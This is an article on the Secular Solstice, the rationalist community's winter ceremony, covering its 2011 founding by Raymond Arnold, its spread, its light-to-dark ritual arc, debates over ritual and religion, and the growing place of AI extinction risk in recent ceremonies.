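# Secular Solstice and the recurring gatherings of the rationalist community

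## What the Secular Solstice is and how it spread

The Secular Solstice is a winter holiday that Raymond Arnold, a web developer, started in New York in 2011. People celebrate it on or near 21 December, typically in large groups, with singing and storytelling, according to the *Secular Solstice* entry on LessWrong, a website where many organisers announce their ceremonies. The evening usually moves from light into darkness and back. Its songs and speeches are about human progress, death and the far future, and people can mean the words without believing in a god. Most people who celebrate it belong to the rationalist community.

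### The rationalist community and its local groups

The rationalist community formed in the mid-2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. The Religion News Service (RNS) article *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* identifies two of these as the community's founding texts: the "Sequences", a long series of essays, and the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yudkowsky's blog, LessWrong, became the community's main online meeting place. Members are interested in reasoning better, and many work on AI. The guest list for the 2025 Solstice in Berkeley included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two safety nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research. The community's boundaries are hard to define, even for people inside it.

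AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Yudkowsky thinks this is the default outcome if companies build superintelligent AI, while other rationalists are less sure.

Rationalists also meet in person, in local groups that draw readers of LessWrong and of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Twice a year Alexander advertises the groups' next meetups so that new readers and occasional visitors will come. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) lists meetups in more than 180 cities. Skyler Crossman, whose title is meetups czar, coordinates the round with the LessWrong team, which creates an event page for any organiser who has not made one.

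That number is the best available measure of the network's size, but it counts planned meetups, some of which are tiny. Sydney's organiser expected between 10 and 30 people. The organiser in Baghdad asked people to write beforehand because nobody had come to the earlier attempts. Beijing's organiser did not know whether the city had any other readers.

### From an apartment to midtown Manhattan

Arnold, a former Catholic, modelled the holiday on his family's Christmas Eve. More than twenty relatives would eat a feast, then crowd together to sing and tell stories for hours. One year he brought a friend who had not known Christmas could be like that, and Arnold realized that many people never have such an evening.

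The words bothered Arnold. The carols drew their force from their writers' belief, which he did not share. "But they weren't true", he wrote, and he knew of no songs with the same beauty and cultural weight about things he did believe. He joined the New York LessWrong meetup and spent a year looking for songs and stories that its members could sing and tell sincerely.

Arnold tried them out on a Friday in December 2011. Posting on LessWrong as Raemon, he reported that about twenty people had come for dinner and "a night of ritual". They lit the apartment with oil lamps, plasma balls and toy lightsabers, and put the lights out one by one as the songs grew darker. For comedy, Arnold borrowed monsters from H. P. Lovecraft, a 1920s horror writer who imagined a universe indifferent to human beings. Like Santa Claus at Christmas, the monsters were there to get people laughing before the serious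 part. Arnold later dropped most of the Lovecraft material. In the report, he already ranked the danger of AI above every other strange-sounding thing he believed.

The event soon drew interest from outside the community. One person who replied to the report, a lay leader of a Unitarian Universalist congregation, planned to try something similar at church the next year.

Attendance grew from about 50 people in 2012, some of them from San Francisco and Boston, to about 150 in 2013, when a few drove in from North Carolina and Ohio. The organisers give these round figures on the holiday's website, Secular Solstice.

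The 2013 ceremony was also a different sort of event, held in midtown Manhattan with a live band. Arnold raised money for it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and planned it for a year. Arnold's *The NYC Secular Solstice*, published afterwards, gives a setlist of 29 items, which filled about two hours. They included songs by Arnold, Bob Dylan and Stephen Sondheim and, near the end, an essay by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

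Sources therefore date the holiday's founding to either 2011 or 2013. Writers who give 2013 count from the first public ceremony. By then Arnold had settled on the name "Secular Solstice", having called the 2011 evening a "Winter Solstice Celebration". The organisers count from the 2011 gathering in the apartment. In *East Coast Rationalist Megameetup 2018* (2018), they advertised that year's New York ceremony as the eighth annual one, which makes 2011 the first, and Arnold wrote in *Future Proofing Solstice* that he created the holiday in 2011. The people and the central ritual were already there in 2011, so it is the better date for the holiday, and 2013 is the better date for its public form.

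### The spread to other cities

By 2013 Arnold was no longer the only host. Boston had a small Solstice, and *Bay Area Solstice* announced another, hosted by local rationalists, for Saturday 7 December. It promised a shuttle from the train station and the first performance of a rationalist choir.

A year later Arnold took stock in *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014). He had advised on or run five events that winter:

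- In New York, which he ran himself, 180 people came. Two secular organisations, Sunday Assembly and Ethical Culture, co-sponsored the evening.
- The Bay Area drew about 130, with what he suspected was the largest choir. He thought it the most openly LessWrong-flavoured of the five.
- San Diego had about 100 adults and 20 children. Sunday Assembly and a local coalition of atheist and humanist groups put it on, and had no connection to LessWrong at all.
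- Seattle had between 50 and 60. LessWrong readers and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) ran a shorter ceremony with improv games and a communication workshop.
- Leipzig held a three-day workshop in which the guests designed their own ritual. Arnold gave the attendance as around 20, and someone who was there corrected it to 13.

That makes about 500 people in total. The Bay Area ceremony was the first Arnold attended without being responsible for it. He went straight from the airport to the dress rehearsal, where about thirty people were stringing up lights, decorating candles and arguing over how to perform the songs. He thought it felt like a real holiday.

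He encouraged each city to experiment, but he did not want the holiday to end up like HumanLight, an earlier humanist festival that he thought never caught on because people could celebrate it on any day and in any way. So he asked organisers to keep the passage from light to darkness and back, and left nearly everything else to them, including whether to have music.

At this stage, Arnold hoped for a mainstream holiday that atheists and sceptics of all kinds would celebrate, and the 2014 figures gave him some grounds for that hope. He estimated that half of the New York audience came from secular groups and that half of the Bay Area audience were friends of friends with looser ties to LessWrong. If everyone in San Diego is also counted, slightly more than half of that winter's celebrants came from outside the rationalist community or from its edges.

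By 2025 Arnold acknowledged, as RNS reported, that the Solstice had largely become a rationalist tradition. Its growth is easiest to follow in the Bay Area, where rationalists are most concentrated. The ceremony there drew about 130 people in 2014 and was planned for 300 two years later, according to the organisers' notice for the *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016). In 2025 it drew nearly 500, so a single audience in Berkeley was about as large as those of all five 2014 events combined. Secular groups are still involved, but in Seattle, at least, they now come as guests. The city's Atheist Church passed on to its members an invitation to the 2025 Solstice there from rationalists and effective altruists.

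### The public Solstice and the smolstice

"Solstice" refers to two kinds of event. A public Solstice is an openly advertised ceremony, often with tickets and a stage. Berkeley's in 2025 took place in a theatre, at a suggested price of $35 (*Berkeley Solstice Weekend*). A smolstice is a small ceremony at home for friends or family. The 2011 evening was closer to a smolstice, though the word came later.

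Arnold has argued that the small gatherings are the real holiday. In a Facebook post from 2019 or earlier, he wrote that the New York ceremony "was an *advertisement* I created for Actual Solstice". He described Actual Solstice as a holiday that people spend with those closest to them, on the solstice itself, and shape for themselves. In his view, a big event was the easiest way to give many people a sense of what they might do at home.

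Jeff Kaufman, who hosts a large community Solstice, quoted the post on his blog and disagreed with it in *Big Community Solstice* (2019). He thinks the public ceremony serves as a serious church, where people believe what they say. Atheists have few other places to find that. Existing churches are built around religion and don't dwell on the ideas Kaufman considers most important.

A family Solstice, by contrast, would have to compete with Christmas, and Kaufman sees no need for one. His relatives have kept Christmas for generations while their beliefs changed. The Jewish immigrant side adopted it as an American holiday, and the Quaker side went from religious to lightly religious to largely atheist. He points out that much of Christmas is older than Christianity, and that converts kept the feasting and the decorated trees but gave them a new meaning. He would like atheist families to gradually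 do the same, and to keep the word "Solstice" for the big event.

Much of this depends on how much it bothers you to sing lyrics you think are false. Kaufman can sing a religious carol with his family because, to him, the evening is about the family. Arnold couldn't do this comfortably, if at all, and the holiday grew out of that discomfort. People who share it have a reason to want a smolstice, and Kaufman's history of Christmas doesn't address that reason.

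The "advertisement" story slightly oversimplifies Arnold's original intentions, though. The family party was certainly his model, but he also wanted a community. In 2011 he wrote, as Raemon, that he wanted people who took these ideas seriously "to be able to find each other". He has since said that the big Solstice took on a larger role than he intended, and that he thinks this is good.

Kaufman's view of the name has mostly prevailed. "Solstice" on its own now usually means the public ceremony, and the small one is called a "smolstice". Arnold himself uses the word in *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), his guide to that winter's events, where he urges people attending a big ceremony to hold a smolstice as well on the night of the 21st. He suggests holding it in a living room, or around an outdoor fire at sunset, where some people take their coats off for a few minutes in the dark to feel the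 cold. One reader posted a printable programme. Nobody counts smolstices, so it isn't known how many people follow the advice.

### Where people celebrate now

Arnold's guide and the replies from local organisers give eleven public or semi-public ceremonies for December 2025.

| Place | Date in December 2025 | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 6 | Theatre, with tickets |
| Montreal | 13 | City address, evening |
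| Maryland, for Baltimore and Washington | 14 | Rural farmhouse, children welcome |
| New York | 20 | Hostel, with tickets |
| Chicago | 20 | Private house |
| Kent, near London | 21 | Weekend retreat |
| Austin | 21 | Potluck and singalong |
| Kansas City | 21 | Arts venue and café |
| Seattle | 21 | Hotel, with tickets |
| Moscow | 21 | AI safety centre |
| Boston | 27 | Hall, no tickets |

Eleven is not many compared with the more than 180 cities that had an advertised meetup. Organisers add themselves to the list on LessWrong, so it would probably miss a ceremony that a humanist society held on its own. Even so, most local groups seem either to hold no public Solstice or to travel to someone else's. The Washington group's newsletter, DC ACX and Rationality Meetups' *DC ACX announcements East Coast Rationalist Megameetup*, invited readers to both the Maryland ceremony and New York's, which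 is held on the same weekend as a large gathering of rationalists from many cities.

December is midsummer in the southern hemisphere, so an organiser in New Zealand held a dinner party in June 2025 instead, close to Matariki, the Māori new year, and left out the singing. Northern groups sometimes celebrate in June as well, in a lighter mood. The announced plan for *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) was an afternoon on the shore at Richmond, California, and a march to the sea with drums at sunset.

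Screwtape (2026) opened *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* on 19 November as a thread where organisers can post their dates for the coming winter. Two ceremonies were posted within the hour. New York's is on 19 December 2026, in the same hostel as last year, and Boston's is on 2 January 2027, with some couch space for out-of-town visitors.

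## How the ceremony works and the dispute over ritual

A Solstice ceremony usually lasts between ninety minutes and two hours. In a guide for other organisers on Secular Solstice, Arnold wrote that his own ran for about two hours, with roughly three-quarters music and one-quarter stories, speeches and readings. The ceremony moves from light into darkness and back, a progression called the Solstice arc, which he asked every organiser to keep.

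### From light to darkness and back

Organisers tend to name the stages of the arc after times of day. New York's 2017 ceremony is a good example because Secular Solstice's *The Thinking Behind The NYC 2017 Setlist* gives its first-time organiser's reasons for nearly every choice.

The evening began in full light, with easy, cheerful songs. Many people in the audience hadn't sung in public since the last Solstice, and some had come alone, so the first song was Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", which most of them knew. The second song set new words to a familiar tune, and in the third the audience only had to sing a short response.

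Dusk was a single song, "That Problem Solved", which starts like the cheerful songs and then turns uneasy. During twilight the songs get harder and the speakers turn to the evening's real subjects. Night is for grief and fear. For the 2020 Solstice, an organiser in Washington chose a translated Twitter thread by an Italian doctor whose town Covid had overrun.

The lights go out gradually as the mood darkens. *Designing Ritual*, Arnold's account of planning the first ceremony, describes a problem he ran into with this in 2011. Snuffing a candle has an effect only in a dark room, especially when it is the last light left, but people can't read the lyrics in a room that dark. Songs simple enough to sing without a text would solve this, but they tend to be loud and boisterous. Some organisers now end the night section with unaccompanied songs that a leader sings a line at a time and the audience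 repeats, so people put down their lyric sheets and watch the singer.

Then comes the Moment of Darkness, when a speaker reads by the light of one candle and someone puts it out. At Arnold's first ceremony, the guests sat in complete darkness before they relit the lamps, according to Secular Solstice. In the Bay Area in 2014, everyone had a candle, and people put them out over the evening until only one was burning. A sombre story followed, and then silence, according to Minding Our Way's *This is a Dawn* (2014).

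The light comes back with a song, and the rest of the evening is hopeful. In New York in 2017, the next song was the Beatles' "Here Comes the Sun", which the organiser liked there because it is shallow and people need to catch their breath after the night section. The last two songs, "Uplift" and "Five Thousand Years", are about the far future.

A couple of Bay Area Solstices departed from the usual emotional arc, staying triumphant for most of the evening with one short sad stretch near the start.

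### The reading in the dark and the song that follows

The best-known text for the candlelit reading is Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God (Spoken Word Version)*, an essay that Arnold shortened for reading aloud. It begins with a memory of believing in God as a child. A child with that belief can assume that somebody would step in before things got too bad. Yudkowsky then imagines a universe with living creatures in it that runs only on fixed rules. Each moment follows from the one before, and if the rules lead to something monstrous, nothing prevents it. Arnold cut some of the essay's bluntest lines, and in *Beyond the Reach of God Abridged for Spoken Word* he regretted losing one of them: "the victims die, screaming, and no one helps them".

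Yudkowsky argues that we live in a universe like that, where people can do their best and still lose everything, and nothing guarantees that humanity survives. He wrote the essay as part of an argument about AI, but Arnold thought its core applied more widely and wanted it to help atheists understand the kind of world they live in, not to argue believers out of their faith. A Boston organiser has summarised the message as humanity having no plot armour, the protection that keeps a story's hero alive because the plot depends on them.

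The light usually returns with "Brighter Than Today", which Arnold wrote for that moment. The song is about a prehistoric woman in pain who discovers fire by striking rocks together, while the people around her try to silence her. By the end, human beings are rising to the stars. The song expresses hope that invention can relieve suffering and that people who persist will have a better future than past. When a New York audience rated the songs at its Solstice, 39 of the 45 people who scored this one liked or loved it, according to figures on Secular Solstice.

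The holiday is mostly about how people have made life better in an indifferent universe. Smallpox is the favourite example of progress. Many organisers use "500 Million, But Not a Single One More", an essay about its eradication, and follow it with a song on the same subject. The ceremony treats death as an evil to fight, which is unusual, since most rites concerned with death try to reconcile people to it. Truth-seeking is also a theme, with readings about wanting to know the worst. The other large theme is mutual help. In a speech in Secular Solstice's *Why Solstice Why Failed Experiments*, the speaker says that there is only nothingness above us, then adds that we still have each other. "Lean on Me" is a popular closing song because it is also about mutual help.

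### Twelve people in a living room

A 2025 Solstice in Copenhagen shows that much of this works without a stage or musicians. Twelve people, three of them new, sat around a large table in the host's living room. A laptop showed the lyrics, and the host advanced the slides with a foot pedal. The following account comes from the notes of the host, who called it the best Solstice they had run so far.

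The host opened with a talk on the virtue of darkness and then, to the guests' surprise, set them a classroom exercise on Bayes' rule. This is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis once you have seen the evidence. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 9 sick ones and 99 healthy ones test positive, so someone with a positive result has only a 1 in 12 chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher. The host suspected most of the guests had never worked through an update like this. The exercise took longer than planned, but all the guests finished it.

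The host switched off the main light during a comic song about ways the world might end. Each guest then lit a candle and named a cherished belief. The host had said that anyone could pass, and two people did. The group then recited the Litany of Gendlin, in which the philosopher Eugene Gendlin says that what is true is already so and that admitting it doesn't make it worse.

Next they put the candles out with their fingers, using the Litany of Tarski: if X is true, I want to believe that X is true; if X is false, I want to believe that X is false. Each guest replaced X with a belief they cherished and pinched out the flame they had lit for it, which makes the possibility of being wrong unusually physical. It was also funny. One man's belief was "I desire to be truth-seeking", which sounded absurd inside a litany about desiring the truth.

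The host used half of the litany for putting out the candles and the other half for relighting the first one. A song, the central speech and "Brighter Than Today" came in between. The speech adapted Yudkowsky's essay "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow", on how an evolutionary process without feelings produced creatures that love each other. A guest read its questions aloud and the host answered them.

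Later the group read Dylan Thomas's "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night". Everyone spoke certain words together, but a volunteer had to begin each stanza alone. The first time, people looked around in silence for five or ten seconds. After that, volunteers began almost at once, which moved the host. Near the end, the guests wrote letters to themselves to read in a year's time. Then they sang "Here Comes the Sun" and went outside for some air.

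The evening had no complete Moment of Darkness because the host left the central candle burning throughout to keep the mood hopeful. The host told the guests afterwards that next year's ceremony would be darker.

### Choosing and testing the programme

Most organisers start from an older programme. The New York organiser of 2017 took the previous year's list, dropped four of the five least successful songs and shortened the fifth. The organiser knew that a ceremony improved a little each year can get stuck at merely good, but thought that any single Solstice would benefit from this approach.

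Some of the changes were about honesty. A song called "A Little Echo" mentioned a pendant from Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. Its optimistic tone suggested that members of the community ought to be optimistic about freezing, so the organiser made the words vaguer. In "When I Die", the organiser changed "I prefer to" to "There's a chance I'll" to avoid antagonising people who accept death. The organiser also cut Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening" because nobody can say exactly what it means, and thought that a group that tries hard not to read meanings into things shouldn't do so at its most solemn moment.

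"Beyond the Reach of God" was also cut. Its thought experiment depends on the disputed idea that creatures in a universe existing only as mathematics would have real experiences. It also contains attacks on religion, and the organiser thought that a community that attacks outsiders at its most sacred moment lets its enemies define it.

In *Boston Solstice Songs*, Kaufman explains that he scores songs for the Boston event on how easily a group can sing them and how well they fit the holiday's themes. "Somebody Will" fits almost every year but loses a lot of points for its tricky melody. In *Brighter Than Today Versions*, he complains that Solstices generally include too many new tunes for people trying to sing along.

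The repertoire is fairly stable. For *A Simple Sing Along Solstice* (2025), a printable programme for groups holding their first ceremony, its compiler wrote a script to count the songs and speeches in an online archive of past programmes.

| Title | Listed as | Uses by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Brighter Than Today" | Song | 38 |
| "Uplift" | Song | 33 |
| "Bitter Wind Blown" | Song | 22 |
| "Hymn to the Breaking Strain" | Song | 21 |
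| Minute of silence | Speech | 17 |
| "Beyond the Reach of God" | Speech | 13 |
| "500 Million, But Not a Single One More" | Speech | 10 |

The compiler acknowledged that New York is overrepresented in the archive and that many Bay Area programmes are missing. New York also repeats its songs more than most cities do, so a song can have a high count because one city keeps singing it. "Brighter Than Today" is not such a case, since Kaufman says every Solstice descended from Arnold's uses it every year.

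### Arnold's case for designing a ritual

Arnold defines a ritual as a symbolic action that changes the person who takes part in it. By this definition, a birthday party might count if it brings the guests closer together, while an ordinary carol concert might not. The definition also gives more reason to worry about ritual, since a ritual that works changes people by some means other than argument.

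Arnold had several reasons for wanting a ceremony anyway. It is fun, and he thought people who dismiss this give up something valuable for no clear gain. It also brings people together. His most ambitious reason was that a ceremony could bring people's emotions into line with what they had already judged to be important. Learning to reason better had helped him identify good things to do, but it hadn't made him care about them. Most of us feel more for one smiling orphan to whom we hand a present than for a million starving strangers. He reported that preparing the first Solstice had brought his own emotions into line with his judgment.

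*Designing Ritual* explains how Arnold designed the ceremony. A new tradition has to feel familiar, so he took the content from Yudkowsky's Sequences, which his guests had read, and the structure from Christmas Eve, the Catholic Mass and the Jewish Seder. He passed around dark chocolate, a fixture of the New York meetup, although he didn't much like it. The group had held a Seder that spring and had grown merrier as they drank wine. Arnold needed the opposite, so he kept the drinking to dinner, and people were sober by the grim parts.

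Arnold described the results as mixed. Some people nearly cried during the dark section, and there were too few uplifting songs afterward to bring them out of it. Arnold didn't have the profound experience he had wanted that night, although he had felt it several times while planning. After three weeks of reading about the cruelty of the universe, he could no longer tell which passages were moving.

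### Judgement and the look of a cult

Readers of the 2011 report quickly raised objections. One warned that if the community sang a catchy song for ten years and then learned that the idea in it was wrong, some people would want to keep the song for tradition's sake. Others were bothered by the resemblance to a cult, especially when people read the Sequences aloud like scripture. In 2012 a commenter objected that reciting litanies about truth by candlelight ties people too closely to the views they are reciting, which is what the litanies warn against.

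An anonymous guest told Arnold that one song, about a future transformed by technology, felt like worship, and he agreed that this was a concern. But he argued that a few evenings of singing influence people much less than the community's year-round discussion of the same ideas, so anyone worried about groupthink should start with the discussions.

That argument shows that the ceremony is probably not the main influence on what rationalists believe. But the ceremony could still be harmful, because the songs reinforce the same ideas as the discussions when people are least inclined to argue.

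The safeguards therefore matter more. Arnold asks people to decide beforehand, "in the light of day", whether they endorse the ideas in the ceremony. He also planned a songbook rule requiring organisers to re-evaluate every part each year and change at least one that nobody had changed before. One commenter proposed that people always be free to stay silent or break from the script to avoid saying something false. The Copenhagen host similarly offers to let guests pass.

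Organisers have corrected errors in the songs, removing a line from "Time Wrote the Rocks" that falsely said the Church tortured Galileo. They have found it harder to give up something they love. In 2017 the New York organiser considered replacing "Brighter Than Today" because people were so attached to it, but kept it. The commenter's fear about the catchy song hasn't come true, but it hasn't been tested either, because organisers haven't yet had to deal with the idea in that song turning out to be wrong.

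Some people also worried about social pressure. Someone who skips board games may just dislike them, but someone who skips a ritual meant to build the community may start to feel that they don't care about the community. A person who attended in 2012 replied that only two of LessWrong's ten top contributors had been there and that Yudkowsky hadn't come either, so those who stayed away included some of the community's most prominent members. This is reassuring about 2012, when the ceremony was new and small, but it is weaker evidence about a Solstice that hundreds of people in one city attend.

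### Barbs at religion

The most careful criticism by someone who doesn't share the community's atheism is Jeffrey Heninger's *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024). Heninger is a Christian who works in an AI safety office, lives in a rationalist group house and goes to church every week. He attended the Berkeley ceremony because several people wanted to know what he would think of it.

He disagreed with the evening's story. In his own tradition, people in trouble may become humble and turn to God. He thought people at Solstice came to the same low point but turned to pride, confident that humanity would solve everything by itself. In *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice*, he also called one talk a sort of "whig history", meaning history simplified into a march towards the present. He didn't expect the organisers to change their worldview, but he did want them to change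 a few small insults.

Heninger judged a line by whether the song needed it. "Song of the Artesian Water", about drilling for water in a drought, has a line about getting water from the devil if the Lord won't send any. He thought this was clever and central to the song. He thought "Brighter Than Today" didn't need its religious villains, who try to silence the inventor of fire. Arnold made them up, the oldest evidence of controlled fire is much older than the oldest evidence of religion, and a song about technology relieving pain doesn't need human enemies. Heninger wrote that lines like these didn't make him want to link arms and sing.

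The Boston organiser who spoke of plot armour replied that Heninger's discomfort was inherent to Solstice, which exists partly to deny the Christian teaching that everything will be all right in the end. Another commenter went further and called hostility to religion one of the community's useful boundaries. A third answered that you can reject something without being hostile to it. The commenter's example was a physics journal, which turns away philosophy papers but doesn't publish physics papers that mock philosophers.

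This last reply seems logically right to me. The plot-armour reply doesn't address Heninger's request, because a speaker doesn't need to invent a prehistoric clergy to tell an audience that nobody will rescue humanity.

The organiser of the 2017 New York Solstice had already reached a similar conclusion from inside the community. By the time Heninger wrote, organisers had also dropped a verse about wicked preachers from "The Ballad of Smallpox Gone".

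### Too much like church

Other people object that the ceremony is already too religious. When the Bay Area Solstice was smaller, organisers found a beautiful church that would have suited it, but many people objected because it had a large cross that nobody could move. In 2012 a commenter described a deep sense of "ick" at the whole idea and asked why everyone couldn't just have a holiday party.

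People who had enjoyed the ritual answered that a party wouldn't replace it, because death and hope are hard to raise over drinks and easier to talk about after a ceremony has brought them up. Some had travelled a long way for the ritual and wouldn't have come for a party. These are reasons to hold the ceremony, but they don't give someone who feels the "ick" a reason to attend, and its defenders mostly didn't claim that they did.

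The ceremony resembles a church service. Heninger recognised its format as that of a plain American Protestant service and wished the speakers had said so from the stage, though Arnold had acknowledged his religious models in writing years before. The borrowing also helps explain the dispute over ritual. One commenter's pagan friend reported the same dispute at large pagan solstice rituals, where some people want their childhood Christmas Eve without the Christianity and others find that atmosphere painful.

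The comparison is less useful for predicting what the ceremony can do, because Solstice comes only once a year. A congregation meets every week, so its members learn the hymns and have many chances to get to know each other. Heninger suggested printing sheet music to help people sing, but one songwriter estimated that transcription would cost about $200 a song for some thirty songs, and few people in the audience could have sung an unfamiliar tune from the page.

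## AI risk as a theme of the ceremony

AI risk has been part of the Solstice since 2011, but for about a decade it was one danger among several and seemed far away. Arnold recalled in *Future Proofing Solstice* that when he created the holiday, the future was comfortably "over there".

Speakers addressed whichever danger felt close each winter. In 2017, Arnold spoke about nuclear war in *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, saying that passing on knowledge takes mentors, curious children and a future for them to live in. He had moved to Berkeley that year and soon afterwards heard that North Korea was testing warheads of more than 100 kilotons and had missiles that could reach the west coast. In Washington in 2020, the danger was Covid.

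In *Solstice, Then And Now*, a speech for a more recent ceremony, Maia Werbos recalls first singing Arnold's songs in early 2012, aged eighteen, and feeling part of an unstoppable movement towards a better world. But Werbos says that to many people in the community, the world has seemed more likely to end soon with each year since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Organisers have responded with more pieces about finding meaning in limited time and being glad of what we have, though this is one organiser's impression rather than a count.

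The newer pieces fit awkwardly into a ceremony that treats death as something to fight. Werbos knew this and told the audience that a Solstice should never glorify involuntary death or human extinction. That year's organisers chose coordination as their theme partly for this reason. Their model was dath ilan, a fictional world created by Yudkowsky, whose people sealed off their history to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Werbos doubted that Earth would ever coordinate that well, but thought people could sometimes partly manage it.

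### Three winters in the Bay Area

Scott Alexander ran the 2022 ceremony, which *Bay 2022 Solstice* (2022) announced for 17 December at a science centre in Oakland. ChatGPT had been out for less than three weeks by then, and Alexander had been looking for volunteers since early September, so most of the planning probably came before its release.

The opening speech, Secular Solstice's *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022), treats doom as a running joke in which the world seems to be dying every winter and people find out every solstice that it was a prank. The speaker admitted that the joke was wearing thin after a spike in the pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power. In 2011 Arnold had asked his guests whether the world would last another five thousand years, and now some people wondered whether it would last another twelve. The speech never mentions AI. It ends by adapting an old joke about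 Jewish holidays: the world tried to kill us, it failed, let's sing. The joke suits winter because the days always get longer again, but nothing comparable guarantees that people will survive a new technology.

Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google, led the 2023 ceremony. *Bay Winter Solstice*, the call for speeches, listed likely themes including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), the scarcity of time and "being okay in a world that isn't". One song was about the hope that the proofs that we'll all die are mistaken, as Lord Kelvin was when he was sure steel couldn't fly. Tchetchetkine wrote new music for it, although she didn't believe that any such proof existed. In *Introduction (Bay 2023)*, Tchetchetkine (2023) told the audience that it was fine to disagree with parts of the programme, because it was "not a liturgy" but a reflection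 from one set of perspectives.

Some people complained that her ceremony wasn't dark enough. This confused Arnold, who wrote in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that he thought it was the darkest big Solstice in the Bay Area since 2019. He suspected that they missed the darkness because they had expected it in a different form.

Ronnie's Awesome List's *Bay Area Winter Solstice* advertised the 2024 ceremony for Friday 20 December at the Freight, a music venue in Berkeley. Ozy Brennan led it and shifted the focus from humanity's fate to the daily lives of people who don't expect to have much influence on that fate. Arnold, who does hope to have some influence, thought it worked for him too. But several people who worry about extinction and want to help prevent it told him they were sad that the evening wasn't for them, and some of them had felt the same about the 2023 ceremony.

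### The "last Solstice" of 2025

For years, Arnold had left most of the planning to others. According to RNS, he hosted in 2025 because he felt some urgency about how fast AI was developing. A few days beforehand, he warned readers that the evening would cover human extinction in "nearmode", meaning as a concrete event that could happen to the people in the room.

On 6 December nearly 500 people filled the 490-seat Freight. Organisers handed out strings of battery-powered fairy lights in the lobby. The evening had a live band and a 28-person choir, and opened as cheerfully as usual with "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Arnold told the audience about the Cold War origins of the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?", and another speaker talked about having a friend's body preserved at very low temperature after death. The chandeliers dimmed slightly with each sadder piece.

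Then Arnold sat on the edge of the stage in the dark. "Guys…" he whispered, his voice breaking. "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this could be the last Solstice. The next song was "The Last Lifeboat".

After that the programme became more defiant, with pieces such as "Not Resigned" and "Brighter Than Today". The house lights slowly rose, and people switched their fairy lights back on. About two hours in, Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, read his adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the threat of nuclear war. Miles said that if AI comes, it should find us working, teaching, singing, playing with children and calling our elected representatives. He added the calls to representatives to Lewis's list of ordinary pleasures and duties.

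Several members of the community then gave short talks on "Living in a Possibly Doomed World". Yudkowsky stood up to say that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The audience finished with "Five Thousand Years", in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

Some of the AI researchers on the guest list worked at companies building the technology Arnold feared. He later reported heartfelt praise from Anthropic employees, from people who rarely think about AI, and from people much more optimistic than he is.

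The ceremony nearly included a segment involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but Arnold cut it because the evening was already too long. Three months earlier, as a trial, he had given Claude the script and asked it to find a missing theme and write a song and a speech about it. Claude answered that the script had songs about catastrophe, grief and determination but none about the daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing if you'll succeed. Arnold agreed. He thought the song was not very good, but he enjoyed the speech, in which a researcher gets puzzling results from a model, laughs and goes back to work because it's Tuesday. The speech was also far better than what Claude had written for the 2022 Solstice.

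### Whether an honest ceremony has to ask

Arnold's case for the 2025 ceremony rests on three claims:

- A ceremony about facing the truth can't avoid the question of whether humanity will survive.
- A large audience can face that question without harm if the ceremony also offers healthy ways to cope.
- An organiser can do this without recruiting anyone to the organiser's own view.

In a speech at New York's 2015 Solstice, published on Secular Solstice, Arnold said he had wanted a holiday founded on the pursuit of truth, even when the truth is uncomfortable. He then criticised his own ceremony for implying that the invention of agriculture was an unambiguous good.

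In 2025 Arnold cited a rationalist saying, "Yes requires the possibility of no". If a ceremony raises the question of whether we're going to make it, but the answer could never be no, the audience learns nothing from a yes. He had worried about this since 2022. Once he put the chance of doom above 50%, he felt the Solstice no longer helped him as he had meant it to.

He thought an organiser could either ask the question or stand up and say, in effect, "I don't know how 500 people can look at this in a healthy way, so we won't." He thought doing neither would betray the holiday's integrity.

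This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that honesty alone didn't require the "Last Solstice" speech, since a short announcement would have been honest too. Arnold chose the speech because he expected many people to have grief about AI that they had never worked through, and he thought the ceremony could help them. His case therefore depends mostly on whether the ceremony helped.

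### Whether a crowd can face it without harm

One reader of Arnold's announcement doubted that there is a healthy way to believe the world will end. The reader compared it to being in a car accident, which can injure you more or less badly but is never healthy.

Another reader replied that people in encircled armies and besieged cities still had to stay calm, do their jobs and help each other. This reader argued that some ways of doing this were better than others, and that "healthy" could just mean the best one available. The first reader mostly agreed, but thought every available way might still feel bad, in which case "healthy" was the wrong word.

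In a further reply, a commenter brought up the staff who protected a seed bank during the siege of Leningrad. They drew strength from honour and from what their work would mean for future generations. But they had a job to do, and the commenter found it unclear how their example would help people who can't affect the outcome.

I think this is the most serious problem for a ceremony of 500 people. By Arnold's account, many of them don't care about the AI question at all. He had wanted the short talks to include someone who wasn't working on existential risk, either because they didn't know what to do about it or because they preferred to live in the present. A few people considered speaking but dropped out because the mood of the event didn't feel right to them, and this was the omission that saddened him most.

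Some people seem to expect the worst from AI and stay calm. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy Brennan quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, who regards AI as a third terminal condition, after ageing and multiple sclerosis. On this view, people who expect AI to kill them face the old human problem of mortality. But Brennan was writing about people who are already calm, so the article can't show whether an evening of songs would calm anyone else.

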